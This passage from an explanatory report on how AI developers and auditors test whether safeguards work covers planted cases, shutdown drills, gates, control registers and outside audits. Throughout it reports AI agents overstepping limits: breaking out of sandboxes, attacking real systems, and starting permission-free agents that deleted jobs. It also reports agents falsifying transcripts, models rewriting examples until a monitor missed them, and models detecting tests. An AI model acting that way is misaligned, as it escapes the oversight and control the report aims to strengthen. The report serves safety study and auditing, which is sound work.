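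A planted case also has to go through the same sampling as real ones. In April, one of Anthropic's monitors covered 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models used tools. If someone sent 300 planted transcripts through that traffic, there would be a 55% chance (0.998^300) that the monitor checked none of them. Giving all 300 directly to the monitor would measure how well it recognises misconduct, but the developer would have to multiply that detection rate by the sampling rate to learn what share of misconduct it catches in the traffic.

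Anthropic has also trained models to misbehave so that it could check whether its usual audit, a battery of tests for bad behaviour, finds the problem. According to the April report, the audits succeeded in earlier exercises of this kind but missed the most recent model, which misbehaved only under conditions the audit did not reproduce. The monitor for everyday use did detect it. The failure showed that the audit should not be the only safeguard against rare behaviour.

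The simplest planted test can be the most valuable. Anthropic runs classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 these classifiers were off for all traffic from the outside contractors who rate its models' answers. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, adds that about 50,000 people had this access and that the setting that turned off the classifiers also stopped their flags from being logged. A later search of the stored conversations found no evidence of worrying misuse.

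If the developer had sent one harmless but forbidden-looking request a day through a contractor's account, it would have found the gap on the first day. Instead, the gap went unnoticed for eleven months, during which there were about 400,000 exchanges a day. Antivirus companies have long had a similar test, a harmless standard file that their products treat as a virus. This kind of test shows only that the program is on and able to react, so the developer would still need varied cases to learn how well a filter recognises real danger.

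### Deliberate disruption

Developers can plant a bad case to test whether a safeguard catches it. They can also remove something the system depends on and check whether the rest keeps working. Netflix popularized this second approach with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen servers in its live service. The program runs during working hours because servers fail anyway, and engineers can deal with a weakness more easily when they are at their desks than in the middle of the night.

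The practice grew into a method called chaos engineering. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many videos customers start each second, and predict that it will hold steady when one component fails. They then break that component for a small share of the traffic and compare that traffic with the rest. If the measure drops too far, they stop at once and fix the weakness; otherwise, they try a larger share.

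Google's yearly disaster recovery exercises also test people. In one scenario, an imaginary earthquake cuts off the company's headquarters, and the other offices have to keep services running without the colleagues they would normally call. Such an exercise can reveal that only one person knows a password or is allowed to approve an emergency purchase, which shutting down a server would not reveal.

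For an AI developer, the most useful things to disrupt are the safeguards and whatever they rely on.

| What the developer disrupts | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The supply of logs to a monitor | Someone gets an alert about the missing data within minutes |
| Access to the list of approved hashes | Servers refuse to load new weights, and those already running carry on |
| The first on-call engineer, who does not answer | The page goes to a deputy with the authority to stop the run |
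| A filter, switched off for one test account | The change appears in a log, and someone asks who made it |

The last of these would have revealed the weakness in the contractors' filter before anyone relied on it. It needs no dangerous request, because the developer only has to check whether switching off a safeguard leaves any detectable sign.

Shutdown drills are the most disruptive of these tests, and a developer can start with much smaller ones. A test should not remove the only safeguard against a hazard that is present at the time. A developer can test the alert for missing logs by stopping the logs during a harmless arithmetic test, but doing so during an evaluation of hacking ability would be reckless. Someone also has to check afterwards that the logs have resumed, just as the lever at Buncefield needed checking after every test.

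### Automatic gates

Planted tests and disruptions happen only if someone decides to run them. A gate removes the need for that decision by blocking a risky action until a check has passed.

The program that loads model weights can check the files against the signed manifest and stop if anything differs. It should also stop if the manifest is missing or the comparison crashes, since a check that lets the weights load when it can't be completed is no better than METR's broken login. The developer can then test the check with the altered file and the stranger's signature described earlier.

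An evaluation gate can test whether a sandbox is cut off from the internet before a run starts. A program inside the sandbox tries to connect to the outside by every route the engineers know about, and a second program tries the same addresses from a machine that has internet access. If every attempt from inside fails and every attempt from outside succeeds, the system issues a pass for that exact configuration. The scheduler will not start the evaluation without a valid pass, and any change to the settings cancels the pass.

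Such a gate would very probably have stopped the Anthropic runs that attacked real systems, but it would not find a flaw that takes skill to exploit. Anthropic therefore asks its testing partners to let the model under test look for weaknesses in the configuration and try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise the trial, which runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Partners should also confirm that the task can be solved.

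Anthropic also gates changes to its infrastructure. It runs automatic tests on new code, where it considers them appropriate, to confirm that the code does not break a rule the company depends on. For example, if two machines should not be able to exchange traffic, a test checks that they cannot.

The company's largest published use of a gate was in April 2026, when it froze its training environments and flagged over 10% of them. One reason for the freeze was a technical error that had let the scoring programs see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. Owners used the freeze to test and repair their environments, and each repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could enter another training run.

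Certification rightly keeps a repaired environment out of training until someone has shown that it works. This matters because training on faulty environments can make a model misbehave. Anthropic deliberately trained one model on 80 environments that it knew could reward cheating. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems, and it misbehaved more than it had before this training. It is less clear how well the new certification finds faults. As of April, the company had not measured how well its existing review of environments worked. It could test the certification by submitting environments it knows are faulty and counting how many are certified.

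A review before deployment can catch only the behaviour that appears during the review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview's behaviour before allowing wide internal use of the model as an agent. The most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use. A short review is still useful, but a model that passes it should be given limited use under close monitoring rather than full trust.

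Every gate also needs an emergency override, and people will use it whenever the gate is slow or wrong. rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an agent following old instructions started other agents with their permission checks turned off. One of these deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. No monitoring covered them, and staff learned of the problem from the damage. An override should therefore record who used it in a log that it cannot switch off, and expire after a few hours. If engineers override a gate every week, the developer should repair the check before the habit spreads.

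### Expiry dates

Under an expiry rule, a control's status returns to "unproven" when its last test becomes too old, even if nobody has found a fault in the control.

To set up such a rule, the developer first chooses the longest acceptable time between tests, using the fault rate and the formula given earlier. It then lists the changes that invalidate a result immediately, such as a new model, a new network or an edited filter. Finally, it decides in advance what has to stop when a result expires, because busy people dismiss an expiry date that is only a reminder.

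Anthropic's second-stage filter shows why the validity of a test result depends more on changes to the safeguard than on the date of the test. The company updates the filter regularly but, as of April, did not check how each update affected the share of misconduct it catches. The result of four out of five therefore applied to a version that an update could replace within days. Under an expiry rule, the filter would have counted as unproven after the first update until someone planted the five transcripts again, preferably with some new ones.

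The February report on Claude Opus 4.6 makes an overall argument that the model is safe enough to use, and it lists conditions under which Anthropic would no longer expect that reasoning to hold for later models. One condition is that a new model has gone through at least five times as many training episodes of a certain kind as its predecessor. A developer could attach similar expiry conditions to each safeguard.

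If a program repeats a test often enough, the latest result is rarely out of date. In its plan of action after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI said it was adding automated probers to regularly test whether its controls work as intended, and decoys that raise an alert if anyone touches them. It is also developing tools that use its models to test the security of research environments, and it hopes to move towards having AI agents continuously attack its own systems. OpenAI has not published how often the probers run or what they have found.

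The breach shows why these probers will need to make new attempts as well as repeat old ones. On 6 July, after engineers had rebuilt the package service, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet by another route. A prober that only repeated those three attempts would have reported throughout that the safeguard was working. A person should also occasionally open a harmless route on purpose to check that the prober finds it.

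### A control register

A developer can keep all of this in one table. The example below is an imaginary company's, as of the morning of 1 December.

| Control and owner | Last test | Result | Test interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash check when weights load (head of servers) | 24 November | Refused all 12 altered files | One month, and after any change to the loading program | Rely on it |
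| Sandbox isolation (head of evaluations) | 1 December | One of eight routes was open | Before every evaluation | Do not start; close the route and try all eight again |
| Transcript monitor (head of monitoring) | 20 October | Caught 57 of 60 planted cases | Three months, and after any new model | Unproven since a new model arrived on 10 November; test again this week |
| Emergency stop for evaluations (on-call manager) | 3 June | Stopped everything in 14 minutes; the limit is 15 | Three months | Expired on 3 September; hold a drill before the next risky run |
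| Anonymous reporting channel (chief lawyer) | Never | None | Six months | Give it no credit; send a test report today |

An ordinary inventory would list all five controls as being in place. Only the hash check has a recent pass on the current system.

The monitor's row needs the most judgement. The monitor caught 57 of 60 cases, a measured miss rate of 5% with a 95% upper bound of about 12%. That may have been good enough in October, but the new model may misbehave or explain itself in ways the old one did not, so the company can't assume the figure still holds. While it prepares new cases, it could keep the new model away from sensitive systems and have people read more of its transcripts.

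Three of the controls protect against the same hazard, a model that attacks outsiders during an evaluation. Suppose the company assumes in its safety case that the sandbox fails 1% of the time, the monitor 5% and the emergency stop 10%. If the failures were independent, all three controls would fail together about once in 20,000 occasions. On 1 December the sandbox is open, the monitor is unproven and the stop has expired, so the company has no current evidence for any of the three rates. Managers who read the register one row at a time could easily miss this, as managers did at Buncefield with the faulty gauge and the disabled switch. The register should therefore group controls by the harm they prevent, and the company should cancel its risky evaluations until at least the sandbox and the stop have passed.

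Some details make the table harder to manipulate. A program can work out each status from the dates, so no owner has to admit to being late. Someone other than the owner should record the result. A failed test should stay in the history after the repair, because a control that has failed three times this year needs testing more often than one that has never failed.

These tests take little staff time. Suppose the hash test takes ten minutes a month, each monitor test takes two people one day, each drill takes five people half a day, and each test of the reporting channel takes an hour. With eight-hour days, that is about 150 hours a year, or a month's work for one employee, plus the automatic sandbox checks.

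### Objections to testing

The tests can cause the harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times in late July 2026 and deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of the runs, models acted against real targets, according to rud.is. The institute was testing the models rather than a safeguard, but anyone who tests a safeguard by giving a model a chance to escape takes a similar risk, which is why the second sandbox is important. Planted material can also do damage if it escapes, for instance if a staged transcript ends up in the next model's training data. The developer should keep a list of planted cases so that it can remove them, and store the list where the monitor cannot read it.

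Staff may learn to pass the test instead of doing the job. Screeners who see the same few fake guns every month will recognise the pictures, and engineers who know the 60 planted transcripts can adjust a monitor until it catches all of them. A separate team should write the cases, replace them regularly and hold some in reserve. Anthropic follows this principle when it corrects a model's behaviour, training on one set of material and checking progress on another. It does not train the model against its main monitors and audits, although it does act on what they find.

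Even unfamiliar cases may be easier to detect than those from an opponent who adapts. The monitor that watches Anthropic's training runs detected about 90% of a set of realistic examples of cheating. When a model rewrote detectable examples once to make them less obvious, the monitor still caught every one often enough for it to count as a severe problem. When the model could try up to 50 times and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second set-up unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against this monitor. Developers should still publish both kinds of figure, since the first alone could give outsiders too much confidence.

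It is less clear that planted tests make people ignore alarms. In the earlier example, where only one flag in 600 was correct, adding 12 planted cases raises the share of flags that deserve attention from 0.2% to about 2%. The reviewer then finds something more often, which Wolfe's results suggest would improve the search. The main danger is that staff will assume a real alarm is another test. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated, and a tired engineer could make a similar mistake. Staff should therefore complete the full response to every alarm before they learn whether it was a test. Tests that wake people up should be rare, but tests that involve only software can run every hour.

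The hardest problem is that an AI model may notice a test and behave better during it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not write this down. Researchers discovered this by examining the model's internal activity, and when they suppressed the signals linked to such suspicions, some kinds of bad behaviour became modestly more common, although deception and power-seeking changed little.

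This objection applies to some safeguards much more than others. A hash check cannot recognise a planted file, and a blocked connection stays blocked even if a model suspects a test. A transcript that people wrote in advance contains misconduct whether or not any model would have behaved that way. The objection matters when a test waits for a model to misbehave, or when the monitor is itself a model that might be more diligent if it suspects a test. Anthropic tried a few scenarios in which a model serving as monitor could have overlooked misconduct by another copy of itself. Anthropic saw nothing worrying, but acknowledges that the scenarios were probably not very realistic. Planting cases among the thousands of real transcripts that a monitor judges in a day gives it fewer clues that it is being tested.

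## How outsiders can check that safeguards are run

A control register helps the company that keeps it, but customers, regulators and businesses that a model might attack rarely see one. They have to judge a safeguard by what the developer shows them, which is weaker evidence when the developer alone has chosen and produced it.

### From a published policy to an outsider's own test

| What the outsider has | What it supports | What may still be wrong |
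|---|---|---|
| A published policy | The company has decided what should happen | Nobody may have built or tried the safeguard |
| A statement that a test took place | The company has made a claim that others can hold it to | The test may have been easy, or the control may have failed |
| The test record | The control reacted to a particular case on a particular date | The company may have shown only its best result |
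| An observed test | The same, with less risk of a false record | Staff may have prepared specially for the visit |
| A test the outsider runs | The control reacted to a case its owner did not choose | The outsider may lack the time, skill or access to test it properly |

Policies are the easiest of these to find. All twelve in METR's comparison include safeguards for deployed models, and eleven include protections for model weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score only 54%.

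Those marks rate only the companies' documents. Anthropic came first, but a reader could not have learned from its policy that some of its supposedly closed test environments had live internet connections. A company with a vague policy might also run excellent drills. The study's more useful finding is that many commitments are too vague for anyone to determine whether a company has kept them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after using public materials to reconstruct a typical AI laboratory and examining it with three methods from safety engineering. It found that published frameworks can leave outsiders unable to verify who is responsible for a safeguard, or whether that person learns of problems.

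A developer's statement that it ran a test is stronger evidence if the developer can be penalized for lying. California's SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A dated claim such as "we rehearsed a full shutdown on 4 March and it took 22 minutes" is stronger evidence than a vague one because an investigator could prove it false.

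Test records give outsiders more detail, but a company can choose which ones to show. If a control works only half the time and the company tests it five times, there is a 97% chance that at least one test passes. Outsiders should therefore ask for the complete list of tests, including failures, before asking for individual records. Records can also be wrong even if nobody at the company has lied. METR found that AI agents at OpenAI had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

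An outsider can also compare a private record with what the company publishes. METR (2026) did this with Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6. It reviewed an unredacted version from February, then a revised version it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revised version, and committed to publishing a new review if any difference affected its opinions.

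Watching a test removes some of these doubts, particularly if the observer picks the time and the case. The table ranks each item by how far an outsider can trust it, but a large amount of weaker evidence can outweigh a small amount of stronger evidence. If an outsider has spot-checked a complete record of 300 varied tests, that record supports a much stronger claim than one observed pass.

### What silence can show

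Outsiders who find no report of a test still know little about whether one took place. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) describes a company that reported emergency controls in a survey but had not published a plan for them.

If a law required developers to publish their shutdown rehearsals, even just the date and result, outsiders could infer more from a developer's silence. Suppose half of a group of developers have rehearsed a shutdown, and none of the others falsely claims to have done so. If 30% of those that rehearsed publish the fact, 59% of the silent developers have never rehearsed, barely more than the 50% in the whole group. If the law led 95% of those that had rehearsed to say so, 95% of the silent developers would never have rehearsed.

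If a company doesn't say whether it has tested its shutdown procedure, outsiders have enough reason to give the procedure no credit, but not enough to accuse the company of never having tested it.

### METR's work inside the companies

The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used those models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its researchers ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. They also asked the companies about their monitoring and collected incidents from public reports, private disclosures and METR's tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports 44 incidents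 in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions.

METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running despite a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

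The reassuring half of that conclusion depends on someone investigating. In July, OpenAI's agents spent about two days inside Hugging Face's systems before OpenAI had begun looking for the attackers, so the breach does not contradict METR's conclusion. But it shows that the conclusion offers little reassurance when an alert doesn't lead to an investigation. METR's summary also cites no timed shutdown at any of the four companies, so its claim that they could stop a rogue deployment is weaker evidence about their shutdown procedures than a drill would be.

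METR has tested AI companies' monitors directly. In early 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitors, in the exercise described earlier, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitors and had also found several new vulnerabilities.

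Both tests are of the strongest kind in the table, and both revealed weaknesses that the companies' own checks had apparently missed. They do not measure how much misconduct the monitors catch in ordinary traffic, which would require a large and varied set of planted cases. METR judged that it would be very hard for the models of the time to disable or fool Anthropic's monitors, but this judgement needs updating as models improve. METR could also repeat its attacks on a later visit to check whether the repairs had worked.

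### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited METR to examine what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit, beginning on 29 July, but invited the team back twice in August, once to clarify how it had built the datasets and once to supply a fuller set of transcripts.

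The day before the first visit, METR published a list of what such investigations require. According to The Decoder's summary, investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or environments, interview staff and search the training data. At OpenAI, the team received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and staff answered its questions. The team could not run the unreleased model that did most of the work. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn that model from its own researchers.

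Critics argued that the result was not independent because OpenAI could redact the text and decline to invite METR again. The arrangement was more independent in some respects than in others.

| Part of the arrangement | What METR and OpenAI agreed or did | Effect on the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 of free API credits | METR did not earn its living from the result |
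| Scope | OpenAI set the dates, and the investigation covered seven specific questions | Earlier incidents and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were outside it |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information, and METR could state whether anything important was missing | Readers can know that something is missing without knowing what it is |
| Future access | METR depends on companies choosing to invite it | METR had a reason to avoid being too unwelcome a guest |

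METR acknowledges that it was conscious of the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. The report is also unflattering to OpenAI, since it describes about 700 agents taking part in an attack on another company. That makes its account of the agents' behaviour fairly credible, despite the restrictions.

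The scope of METR's investigation limits what outsiders can learn from it more than the redactions do. It excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned repairs, and METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. The investigation is therefore good evidence about what the agents did, but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's staff ran their safeguards properly or whether the new ones work. A reader who knew only that independent experts had examined the incident could easily assume that they had checked the safeguards too.

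The three-person team had generous access but could not read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which were extremely long. It delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. In one case, an AI reader failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive. The team relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. An outside reviewer could reduce that problem by using a model from a different developer and planting known cases in the transcripts to see how many it finds.

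### Levels of assurance

"Independently reviewed" can describe two days of reading or a year of inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What distinguishes it | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines particular systems | The best existing practice, and the proposed minimum for all advanced AI |
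| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a view of the whole organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The auditor takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out deception serious enough to change the conclusions | Not yet feasible |

METR's Frontier Risk Report appears to fall between the first two levels. It covered models in internal use at four companies, which is broader than a review of one product, but most of its information about monitoring came from the companies themselves.

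The levels rate the audit, not the company. An auditor could conclude in an AAL-2 audit that the emergency stop does not work, and the company could still truthfully advertise the audit as AAL-2. Buyers and regulators therefore need to know the audit's scope and findings as well as its level, just as a reader of a SOC 2 report needs to know whether it covers how controls operated or only how they were designed.

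Brundage and colleagues propose that audit conclusions also expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They suggest periodic deep reviews for slow-changing matters such as governance, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for settings that change daily.

Some of the listed authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI systems and would presumably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. Its recommendations on payment and quality control therefore deserve particularly close examination. They are among the stricter ones, and include disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods before people move between auditor and developer, and a body with power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

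### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to have environmental audits, and the plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year randomised experiment that tested an alternative.

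Under the old audit system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. Some plants kept this system. For the others, researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate reports. The reforms sharply reduced these false reports, and the plants with reformed audits then cut their pollution.

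An auditor of AI safeguards who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Repeat checks can be effective even if they cover few of the tests. If a company's auditor has falsified 20 of 200 test results and a second team repeats 20 tests chosen at random, the team has about an 89% chance of picking at least one of the false ones. An auditor who knows this has a strong reason to report honestly.

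Repeat checks require something that a second person can measure again, such as a hash check, a sandbox, a monitor reading planted cases or a timed shutdown. It is much harder to recheck an opinion that a company has a good safety culture, or that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer. The Gujarat results therefore support audits of safeguards more than audits of overall risk.

Random assignment would also work less well in AI. Gujarat had many plants and auditors, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, and few organisations have the skills to test their controls. If there are only three qualified auditors, each will audit the same developer every few years and may hope to work there one day. The Gujarat experiment also changed several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of central payment.

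An auditor can depend on developers for access even when it doesn't depend on them for money. METR accepts no fees for such assessments and reported commitments of about $71 million from funders over six months, yet it admits that it worries about whether developers will invite it back. A legal right of entry would make an auditor like this more independent than a central fund would. A body other than the developer would also have to choose the scope of the audit, because otherwise a company could admit an auditor and still direct them away from the broken control.

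### Duties to plan, test and audit

Rules for AI developers still ask mostly for documents.

| Rule | Document | Test | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer must publish a safety framework | The developer must do what its framework promises | The framework covers the use of outside assessors, but the law requires no audit |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Developers must document their evaluations and how they manage risk | The Act requires adversarial tests of the most capable models | The voluntary code calls for outside evaluators, with exceptions |
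| White House Accord | Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027 | Depends on those standards | Signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 |

California's SB 53 makes a developer's specific promises enforceable, which gives a cautious lawyer a reason to remove them. A developer that promises to rehearse its shutdown every three months has to do it, but could probably comply without a single drill if it promised only to "maintain appropriate procedures". New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to SB 53, also centres on a published framework and so has much the same weakness.

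European law goes further by requiring actual tests, but these mainly cover what a model can do and whether people can misuse it. A developer could attack its own model thoroughly and still never find out whether the engineer on night duty has permission to stop an evaluation. The code of practice also requires signatories to make a board or similar body responsible for assurance that their risk management is adequate. A board could meet this duty through an internal audit team, which would have better access than any outsider but would work for the company it was checking.

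The White House Accord is the only one of the three under which several leading American developers have agreed to a deadline for bringing in auditors. Reuters reports that six have agreed and that the Accord is voluntary. But the deadline falls a month before the standards are due for the controls the auditors may have to check. Hiring an auditor, like writing a policy, also doesn't show that a safeguard works. The first evidence of that will come when an auditor reports having seen the safeguard tested, and the companies could still limit the first audits to how safeguards are designed.

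Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, in addition to the developer's own evaluations and independent assessments. Because this testing is tied to release, it would miss risks that arise during internal evaluations, as the Hugging Face breach did. Europe's reporting duties have the same gap.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would place independent examiners inside the companies, as the Pentagon stations staff in its contractors' factories. It argues that outside researchers now usually arrive after something has gone wrong. An examiner already on site could watch a sandbox check before a run, or read an alert the day it came in. But an examiner who works beside the same engineers for years may grow sympathetic to them, so examiners should change posts regularly and answer to an outside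 employer.

A rule can require a developer to run a control without prescribing any technology, whereas a company could comply with most existing rules by writing a paragraph. For example, the rule could require the developer to stop all internal evaluations of its most capable model at least once a quarter, at an hour that an outside examiner chooses, and to record how long the stop took. The developer would report the result whether it passed or failed. After a failure, it would suspend its riskiest evaluations until a second attempt succeeded.

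### Secrecy, security and cost

Developers have good reasons to keep some facts about their safeguards secret. A list of everything a monitor misses would help people evade it, and transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models. But knowing that a test took place, and when, helps an attacker very little. METR has published that it found new vulnerabilities in two companies' monitoring, and that alone would not let anyone exploit them. If disclosing a result would be dangerous because a failed control has not been fixed, the company can tell a regulator at once and the public after the repair.

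When auditors need secret material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some of it only to certain members of the team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. This method has a long record in finance and security testing. They also suggest using AI to summarise records too sensitive to share. That raises the same problem METR had with its AI readers, so an auditor would have to check samples of the summaries against the originals.

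The security objection is stronger, because an auditor with access to several developers is an attractive target. After the theft of METR's key, attackers also systematically probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. An auditor should therefore hold as little sensitive material as possible. To check weight loading, for example, an auditor can watch the server reject an altered file without having a copy of the weights. Work that must involve secrets can stay on the company's machines, as METR's did at OpenAI.

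Letting outsiders test safeguards carries another risk, because a careless attack on a monitor could disable it while real agents are running. The precautions for the company's own tests apply to outside tests too.

The resources needed for an outside check depend heavily on what the outsider does. The investigation at OpenAI took three people six days on site, plus $400,000 in credits and the time of staff who were still dealing with the incident. Each test of a company's monitoring took one or two experts three weeks. Requiring that much for every control at every small developer would be wasteful, and Microsoft reasonably proposes that outside scrutiny should increase with the risk. The Frontier Model Forum lists forms of outside testing that need fewer resources, such as programmes that give researchers access and bounties for people who report flaws.

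Observing the developer's own tests takes even less time. If those tests take the 150 hours a year estimated earlier, an examiner who attends a random tenth of them needs about 15 hours a year, plus travel. The developer would not know in advance which tests the examiner would attend, so it would have to prepare all of them properly.
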